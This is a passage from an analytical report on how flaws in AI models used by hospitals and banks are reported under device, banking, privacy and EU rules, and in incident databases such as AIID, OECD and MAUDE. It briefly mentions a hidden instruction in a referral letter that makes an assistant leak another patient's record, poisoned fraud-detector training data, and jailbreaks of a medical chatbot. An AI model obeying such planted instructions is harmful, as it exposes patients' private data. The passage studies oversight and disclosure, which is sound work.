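Device reporting rules do not cover all the software a clinic uses. In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for its recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. An X-ray classifier clearly does not qualify. A risk score is a less clear case, because a nurse may see the patient's laboratory values without being able to tell how the score combined them. The FDA has revised its interpretation of the exclusion more than once.

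Hospitals ran Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA clearance. Other hospitals learned of the Michigan researchers' findings about it through a journal and the press. An AI scribe that only writes notes, like Heidi Health's, may also fall outside device law, and so may a symptom assistant that its supplier describes as a source of general information. Either tool can still show a wrong dose to someone who acts on it.

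Privacy law can apply to flaws that device law does not cover. If a hidden instruction in a referral letter makes an assistant reveal another patient's record, a US hospital may have to notify that patient within 60 days and report the breach to the federal health department, which publishes breaches that affect 500 people or more. Unlike most of the duties described here, this one requires telling the affected patient. It would not apply if the same assistant wrongly told a patient to double a dose of blood thinner, because no private data would have leaked.

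### Model risk management in banks

Bank supervisors expect banks to find flaws in their own models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. In its letter, the Federal Reserve told banks to watch for the consequences of decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

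The practice starts with an inventory of the models a bank uses or is developing. Before the bank first uses a model, validators normally examine its design, assumptions and data. They then compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and the bank keeps monitoring it. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", or critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. An outside finder may have the expertise and independence but has no influence within the bank.

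Suppose a bank's credit score predicts that 10% of recent movers will default, but only 6% of those who get a loan do. A validator who checks that group can find the error even if no borrower complains. The validator reports it to the people responsible for the model, who may recalibrate it or restrict its use. Bank examiners may also read the finding. US rules generally forbid a bank to reveal examiners' conclusions about it, so neither a refused applicant nor another bank that had bought the same score would learn of the error this way.

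This confidentiality may encourage banks to be more open with examiners about their weaknesses, and it avoids public findings that could alarm depositors. Examiners are also well placed to notice when several banks have the same problem with one vendor's score. They could coordinate disclosure by warning other banks without naming the bank where they found the problem, but the model guidance contains no instruction to do so.

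The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends that banks validate vendors' products and check their results against outcomes, even when vendors withhold a model's code, data or methods. Most hospitals do less to check the risk scores they buy. However, the guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and refusing a good borrower may cost a bank very little, even though it can lead to the borrower losing a house.

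The revised guidance has limited force and scope. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover a customer-service assistant built on a language model. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

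Supervisors have started to fill the gap for generative AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that regulators were asking banks about AI during routine examinations. On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners whose title is the agency's new term for AI. The framework has sixteen components and is meant mainly for generative systems and agents in activities such as credit decisions and fraud detection. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider what would happen if a system failed, and notes that a simple program with authority to move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that drafts internal documents.

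Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists incidents and remediation payments to customers among the matters banks may report internally. The framework creates no new duty to report them outside the bank, and its recommendations are not enforceable. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request concerned cyber risks from AI, but the same policies could discourage an examiner from pressing a bank about a flawed credit score.

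### Incident reports from banks

US banks must tell their regulator about a serious security incident within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). Regulators have promised to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own data within 72 hours, but only in an unenforceable memo.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets a tighter timetable. A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final one within a month of the intermediate report.

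Under DORA, an incident must compromise the security of a bank's network or information systems. It is major if it also affects critical services and either involves malicious access that could lead to data losses or exceeds at least two thresholds, such as those for the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and the cost. If an attacker poisons a fraud detector's training data and the bank lets through thousands of fraudulent payments, the bank may well have to report it. If the detector fails to recognise a new kind of fraud, or a credit score is wrong for recent movers, DORA's deadlines do not apply because the systems are secure.

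DORA does more to warn customers than most financial rules. Banks must tell clients without undue delay about a major incident that affects their financial interests, and must have plans for responsibly disclosing major incidents and vulnerabilities to clients and, where appropriate, the public. They must also keep a register of their technology suppliers, including the subcontractors behind critical services. If that register named the base model used in each product, a bank could find out within minutes whether a newly published model flaw might affect it.

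From December 2027, Article 73 of the EU AI Act may require the provider of a credit-scoring model to report unlawful discrimination by the model, even if no system was breached. But the Act does not classify fraud detectors as high-risk credit systems, so the duty might not cover a detector that repeatedly blocks one ethnic group's payments.

### Why lenders keep their models secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for fraud detection. If criminals learn that a bank rarely checks transfers below a certain amount, they can split a large theft into smaller ones. Fixing the detector may take weeks, and during that time criminals could use the published weakness against any customer. Lenders make a similar argument about credit scores. An applicant who knows that recent movers get lower scores could give an old address. Vendors also want to stop competitors from copying models that were expensive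 to develop.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for credit than for fraud. Borrowers who pay their bills on time because they know a score rewards it become safer borrowers. FICO, the best-known US credit-scoring company, publishes the approximate importance of the main factors in its score, and lenders still use the score. US lenders must also give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, so they cannot keep everything secret.

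A bank can usually disclose an error without disclosing the model. Telling recent movers that their score was wrong, and inviting them to reapply with proof of their new address, gives fraudsters almost no useful information. Under the harm model used earlier for embargoes, publication would enable almost no attacks, while continued silence would cause appreciable harm. Publishing a weakness in a fraud detector may well cause more harm than silence, so a private report to the bank and its vendor makes more sense.

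Supporters of confidentiality can reply that supervisors protect borrowers because they can see the model and its data. That protection depends on supervisors looking for the right problem. Two US lending cases show that outsiders' public tests and complaints can supplement supervision, but can also badly mislead when the outsiders lack access to the data.

### Upstart

Upstart supplies banks with a lending model that has used information about applicants' education as well as their finances. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, told the company it did not intend to take action over the model under fair-lending law. In return, Upstart shared test results with the bureau. In 2019 the bureau reported that the results for minority applicants showed no disparities that required further analysis under the agreed plan.

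In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test in which it requested loan quotes for borrowers who were identical except for the college they had attended. On a $30,000 five-year loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University.

Upstart objected to the method, and the test had too few quotes to show that Black borrowers pay more on average. But because only the college differed between the quotes, they were good evidence that the college affected the price. The bureau's results came from comparing outcomes for whole groups of applicants, so both findings could be true. Any applicant could also check the advocates' finding, whereas the bureau's evidence came from the company.

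The dispute led Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to agree in December 2020 that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor the model independently. The firm received access that outside finders lack and published its findings in a series of reports. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate and identified an alternative that would narrow the gap. Upstart disputed that the alternative was accurate enough to be viable. The monitoring ended in 2024 with the two sides at an impasse.

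More than three years of expert access therefore did not produce an agreed fix, but it shifted the debate from a handful of quotes to the much better question of how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity. The monitor had no power to force a change, but readers could see what it had recommended and why Upstart disagreed, which borrowers could not have learned from a supervisor's confidential finding.

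### Apple Card

The Apple Card complaint began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the new card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar difference between his and his wife's limits. Staff reportedly could only attribute the decision to the algorithm. They then raised the limit for Hansson's wife, which resolved her case but did not show whether anything was wrong with the model.

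New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and set the limits, and examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 the department reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, and that men and women with similar credit histories had generally received similar results. Spouses who share money can still have different credit histories, for example if one has mostly used cards on the other's account. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

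As with a single wrong output, two striking cases justified examining the data but could not establish bias, yet for 16 months many people could assume that they did. Outsiders could not have settled the question because they had neither the model nor the other applicants' credit histories. If the bank had been able to explain the credit limits when customers first asked, it might have avoided most of the controversy.

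The state also took the unusual step of publishing the result of its inquiry. In a routine examination, the finding that cleared the bank would probably have stayed confidential, just as a finding against it would have. Secrecy can therefore hurt a lender whose model is sound. A published summary of the data would have helped Apple Card customers in 2019 whether or not the evidence supported the bank.

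### The duties compared

Medical authorities mainly respond to injuries, and financial authorities to security failures and risks to the bank. The table shows that discovering a model flaw triggers few of the reporting duties in either system.

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Healthcare** | | | | |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | A vulnerability with uncontrolled risk | Customers and an information-sharing organisation | 30 days to warn, 60 to fix, as conditions for leniency | Sometimes a notice |
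| US device reports (Part 803) | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days, or five working days if urgent | Edited reports in MAUDE |
| US corrections and removals (Part 806) | The maker acts to reduce a risk to health | FDA | 10 working days | Usually a recall entry |
| EU serious incident reports | Serious harm, or a failure that might have led to it | National device authority | Two, 10 or 15 days | Safety notices after corrective action |
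| EU trend reports | A significant rise in lesser incidents or side effects | National device authority | No fixed number of days | Usually nothing |
| **Finance** | | | | |
| US model risk management | Validation, monitoring or an examination | Bank managers and, on request, examiners | None | Nothing |
| US bank incident reports | A serious computer-security incident | Bank regulator | 36 hours | Usually nothing |
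| DORA | A major technology incident | Financial supervisor | Four hours after classification and 24 after awareness, then two further reports | Clients hear if it affects their finances |
| **Both** | | | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, limited for medical devices to fundamental rights | Market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, from December 2027 for credit and August 2028 for devices | No general right to see reports |

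## What AI incident databases record

Few of the reports that device makers and banks send to the authorities become public. People who want to know how AI fails in hospitals and banks rely mostly on databases that collect incidents from the news or volunteers. For medical devices, they can also search the FDA's MAUDE database.

These databases describe events and may lack the product details found in a vulnerability record. A hospital could learn from the CVE record for Orthanc which versions had the flaw, what kind of file triggered it and which version to install. An incident record of the blood-thinner case might give the date, the injury and the assistant's brand name. Staff at another hospital would learn from it that an assistant can give such advice, but not whether theirs runs the same version of the model, which questions trigger the error or whether anyone has corrected it.

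An advantage of an incident record is that somebody can file it without understanding what caused the failure. It may also be evidence that the failure has hurt a patient, whereas a flaw report can only be used to predict such harm.

### Five collections of AI failures

Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors group news reports about the same event into one record. Independent researchers curate the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository by hand. The OECD's monitor uses software to collect and classify news articles, and takes no submissions. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes reports of weaknesses as well as events. MITRE's ATLAS project runs a scheme for organisations to share incidents with one another.

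The AIID's size in the table comes from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and the size of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* comes from the monitor's front page in November 2026. For AIAAIC, the table gives the number of entries in the data set behind *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), so the repository may be larger. The AVID figures are from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

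| Collection | Who submits | Checks | What the public sees | Size | Healthcare and finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Anyone | Editors match reports to incidents and word claims as allegations | All records | About 1,600 incidents | No sector in the core record |
| AIAAIC | Anyone | Researchers curate entries by hand | All records | At least 1,478 entries | Has a sector field |
| OECD monitor | Nobody | Software classifies news articles | Summaries, tags and links | About 18,935 incidents and hazards | Has industry tags |
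| AVID | Contributors | AVID assigns an identifier and a type of risk | All records | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | Sorts by type of risk, not by sector |
| MITRE ATLAS incident sharing | Organisations | MITRE anonymises what it shares | Nothing, as participants share reports privately | No public count | No public count |

None of these databases offers a reliable count of failures in hospitals and banks. The OECD's tag for financial services does not necessarily mean that a bank's own model was at fault. Three entries with that tag from 9 and 10 November 2026 instead concern a fraudster who forged takeover documents with ChatGPT, a police warning about cyberattacks and a forecast of job losses in Germany. Atherton sorts the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 into ten groups, and the largest is scams, with 27. No group covers healthcare or lending, and a surgical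 navigation system appears alongside robotaxis and delivery robots. Researchers can add a sector to an AIID record through optional classifications, but most records lack them.

The AIID also depends heavily on a few people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that seven submitters supplied more than 70% of its incidents, and that Atherton alone supplied 23%. Atherton warns against reading clusters of records as a measure of how often harm occurs. The latest batch has many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then worked backwards through the local news. If an editor searched for incidents at dialysis clinics in the same way, the database would appear to show a sudden rise in AI problems there.

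*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that databases built on media reports miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A firm that sells risk scores to hospitals, for example, may be unknown to reporters. The definition of "incident" also varies. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), AIAAIC includes events that only potentially cause harm but requires that they become public, which would exclude a risk score that fails in one ward without anyone reporting it publicly.

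AVID comes closest to what a deployer needs. One of its 2025 reports names a downloadable model that classifies text as positive or negative, and describes how the model's output for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" varies with the country. Anyone with a copy of the model can test this in a minute. But AVID's visible vulnerability entries all date from 2022 and 2023, and only two of its reports are from 2025, so a hospital that searched it for a current product would probably find nothing.

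### The OECD's entry on Doctronic

The OECD monitor has an entry on Doctronic's prescription service in Utah, titled *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah*. The entry consists of a two-sentence summary, an explanation of why the event belongs in the monitor, some tags and a list of news articles. Software wrote the summary and the explanation. According to the summary, Utah launched a chatbot that renews prescriptions without a doctor's visit, and medical professionals are concerned about patient safety, drug interactions and oversight.

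The tags classify this as an "AI incident" with physical injury to consumers, although the summary mentions no injured patient. The explanation cites the concerns of medical boards and experts as grounds for saying that the system "has already led to or is causing harm or significant risk of harm". Under the OECD's own definitions, a risk without actual harm is a hazard, not an incident. Utah's AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the pilot's early months. A count of medical AI injuries based on these tags would include one that nobody has shown to have occurred.

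The monitor classed a similar warning differently. Bulgaria's ombudsman objected to a proposed system that would select medical disability decisions for review, and the OECD's software labelled the event a hazard because no harm had occurred. The labels may differ because Doctronic's system was already in use, but use alone does not show that a system has caused harm.

A clinic considering Doctronic would also want to know what goes wrong and when. The entry does not distinguish the public chatbot that Mindgard manipulated from the Utah renewal service, and it gives no model version, inputs that cause errors, or fix. Some of this information is in Mindgard's published test and the state's documents, and a human editor could have added it to the summary next to the relevant concerns.

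The OECD's monitor also includes pages that do not describe failures. For example, *AI Clinical Decision Support System Reduces Vascular Events in Stroke Patients* (2026) summarises a trial in 77 Chinese hospitals in which an AI system reduced new vascular events by 27%.

Replacing the software with people would not solve everything. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts independently rated the severity of harm in ten AIID incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' agreed ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other. The test was small, but it suggests that gaps in the news reports are a bigger problem than whether a person or a model rates the incidents. If an article omits how badly a patient was hurt,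 both have to guess.

### What MAUDE contains

MAUDE has a firmer basis than news coverage, because manufacturers are legally required to report certain events and each report concerns a particular product. It is also unusually open. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) found public sources in only three jurisdictions, the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, and the British source contains manufacturers' safety notices instead of the original reports.

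The most detailed study of AI devices in MAUDE is by Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. They started from the roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and their final data set has 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, and the other is Dario, a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, with 275. (The paper's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the top four product codes account for 82%.)

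These totals do not show that the two products are dangerous. MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a reporting rate. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two makers may be more diligent about reporting. Some of the Dario reports describe user error, such as an expired cartridge of test strips. Conversely, a remote patient monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the staff who needed them.

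The labels can also be misleading. Makers classed 857 of the 943 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. In both death reports, the spouse of a Dario user had told the company about the death, and neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake.

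Many reports also lack facts an investigator would need. All 943 omit the event's location, 32% omit the date and 30% omit the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% omit the date and 13% omit the occupation. Location matters more for AI than for most devices because a model may work at one hospital and fail at another.

Other researchers have counted reports on AI devices and reached quite different totals. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports, 16% of which described actual harm. One mammography product accounted for 69% of the 266 reports, and problems with the data going into a device contributed to 82%. Algorithm errors were the main contributor in only 25 reports. Lin and colleagues, who studied FDA summaries and also covered events after sale, found reports for just 36 of 691 devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room,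 reports arise of botched surgeries* has the largest count.

| Count | Period or cut-off | AI devices searched for | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier analysis | 2015 to October 2021 | 508, before screening | 266 | 25 | 1 |
| Babic and colleagues | 2010 to 2023 | About 950 | 943 | 84 | 2 |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to November 2024 | 691 | 489 | 30 | 1 |
| Reuters | 2021 to October 2025 | 1,357 | At least 1,401 | No total | No total |

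Lin and colleagues searched a year after the end of Babic and colleagues' data but found about half as many reports. The difference in periods does not fully explain this gap. Researchers have to match a list of AI devices to MAUDE, and the result depends on whether they match by clearance number, product code or name. Even a correct match shows only that the device contains AI. Of the reports that Reuters counted, at least 115, or about 8%, mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The others may describe a broken cable, or may involve the model without mentioning it.

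### TruDi and the question of cause

The same Reuters investigation covers the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly occurred after the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

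Reports about TruDi rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, roughly nine times as many per year. Reuters gives no figures for how often surgeons used the system, so it is unclear whether the rate per operation changed. The FDA cautions that it sometimes receives several reports about one event and that reports alone cannot establish blame. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries.

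It is also unclear whether the learned part of TruDi could have caused this kind of error. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Showing the tip of an instrument in the wrong place sounds more like a tracking problem, although the tracking and the machine learning may interact in ways an outsider cannot see.

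TruDi could display a wrong location for a reason that may have nothing to do with AI. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) covers two builds of software version 2.3.1 when surgeons used them with two models of curette, a scraping instrument. The displayed position of the curette's tip could then differ from its true position. Acclarent asked customers to stop using the combination until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA lists the cause as a software design change. The record does not mention AI or connect the fault to either stroke.

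For a hospital, the recall is far more useful than the incident records. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1436* (2026) describes the first stroke, from June 2022, and *Incident 1528* (2026) describes the second, from May 2023. Both identify the surgeon, the companies and the allegations, but neither gives a software version, a condition that triggers the fault or a fix. The first record cites the Reuters article, and the second adds a Futurism article that relies on it. Editors created the records in March and June 2026, more than three years after the operations.

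To find out whether the AI contributed, an investigator would need the software version, the instrument from each operation, and the system's logs. The investigator could then replay the recorded positions with the learned component switched off and see whether the error remained. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that public databases can reveal trends in AI incidents generally, but that developers and deployers usually keep the data that would reveal causes.

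### Errors that produce no report

MAUDE does receive reports of visible errors. In June 2025 a report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue. Someone who knows what a fetus looks like can spot a wrong label, but cannot tell that a probability is wrong just by reading it.

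Babic and colleagues use the example of a device that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. With accurate predictions, about 80 would have the disease, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so 30 is more than 12 standard deviations too low.

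But those patients may be spread over 50 hospitals, with two at each. At about half of the hospitals, both patients will be healthy. An accurate device would produce that result 4% of the time, which is uncommon but not enough reason for a busy doctor to file a report. The evidence is weak at any one hospital and becomes overwhelming only when someone combines the cases. Nobody can do that with MAUDE, because it contains the cases that people thought worth reporting and not the far larger number in which the device gave a prediction and nobody complained.

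Changes over time are just as hard to report. A hospital's patients may become older than those in the training data, which researchers call covariate shift, or the relation between symptoms and disease may change, which they call concept drift. Either can make a model perform worse without any event that fits MAUDE's categories. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and Babic and colleagues point out that neither the doctors nor the maker would normally consider this reportable.

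A risk score that underestimates the risk for patients over eighty could harm people for years without a single report, so a lack of reports in MAUDE is not evidence that a model works equally well for everyone.

### No public equivalent in finance

Finance appears to have no counterpart to MAUDE that would let the public search reports of faulty credit scores or fraud detectors by product. The closest substitute in the United States may be the complaint database that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened to the public in 2012. A refused applicant can complain there about a lender but usually cannot name the model. Like device reports, complaints can also miss model errors, because a single refusal does not look like an error.

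Listed companies have to tell investors about significant risks in their filings, so researchers have searched those filings for AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 incidents to disclosures by type of risk. Under this method, a bank's warning that its algorithms could be biased counts as disclosing a bias incident, even if the bank never mentions the incident. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* is stricter and separates filings that discuss the incident itself from those that mention only its legal consequences or the same general kind of risk. Banks write these filings for shareholders, so a credit union that bought the same scoring model as a bank would not find the model's version number in the bank's filings. A privately owned vendor may not have to file anything.

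### Linking the records

A hospital would gain most from being able to trace an injury report to the affected version and its fix. At present, someone has to make that connection by hand. Ren and colleagues searched European safety notices for the names of AI devices and their makers and got 909 matches. Removing notices about accessories and other irrelevant matches left 686, and removing duplicates left 179.

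The results suggest that combining sources is worthwhile. Makers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both MAUDE and the European notices, but only 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. The comparison is partly circular because a European notice and an American recall may describe the same correction. Ren and colleagues nevertheless argue that a unified surveillance system could make safety problems easier to detect.

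The simplest improvement would be to include the product's device identifier and software version in every incident record, as the TruDi recall does. An editor could then link the record to any recall, CVE record or flaw report with the same details. Longpre and colleagues' format for flaw reports already lets software connect a model to its maker, so it could probably carry such links. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) goes further for AI agents by requiring fields on how the failure happened. Its comparison found that these fields are optional or not explicit in the general databases.

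Making a field compulsory does not guarantee that people will provide the information. MAUDE has a field for the location of an event, but it was blank or marked "no information" in every report that Babic and colleagues examined. A volunteer who writes an AIID record from a newspaper article has no way to find the software version, but the hospital does. The most useful rule might therefore be to require hospitals to save the version and settings whenever they suspect an AI system of contributing to harm.

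Links can also mislead. If an editor connected the TruDi strokes to the 2023 recall, readers would assume that the recalled fault caused them, which nobody has established. Each link could have a status, such as "same product", "suspected cause" or "confirmed cause", with the name of whoever made the judgement. Babic and colleagues want an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before makers file their reports. This would improve the reports, but an investigation can take months, and other hospitals need to hear about a dangerous device sooner. It would be better for the maker to file on time and for an investigator to correct the record later.

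Companies and hospitals may report less if a public link could become evidence in a lawsuit. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* cites research from other safety-critical fields where the number of recorded incidents depended heavily on incentives and on whether people could report confidentially or without punishment. This is a good reason for MITRE's scheme to be private, but clinics outside it learn nothing from it. A public record linking unfixed jailbreaks to the hospitals that run the affected models would also help attackers. The public version could omit the hospital's name and the method of attack but still include the product, the version and the protective measure.

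None of these links would help with statistical errors, because there is often no incident to link. Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA an update every quarter if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use, and that they check performance across groups of patients. They accept that it is hard to define a significant change and that makers will not always know when the patients have changed. Makers would also be checking their own products. Hospitals could reduce the last two problems by reporting to a shared register how many patients over eighty deteriorated and how many of those the score had flagged. A small hospital with five such patients a year could not detect the flaw from its own figures, but it could be detected in the combined figures of a hundred such hospitals.
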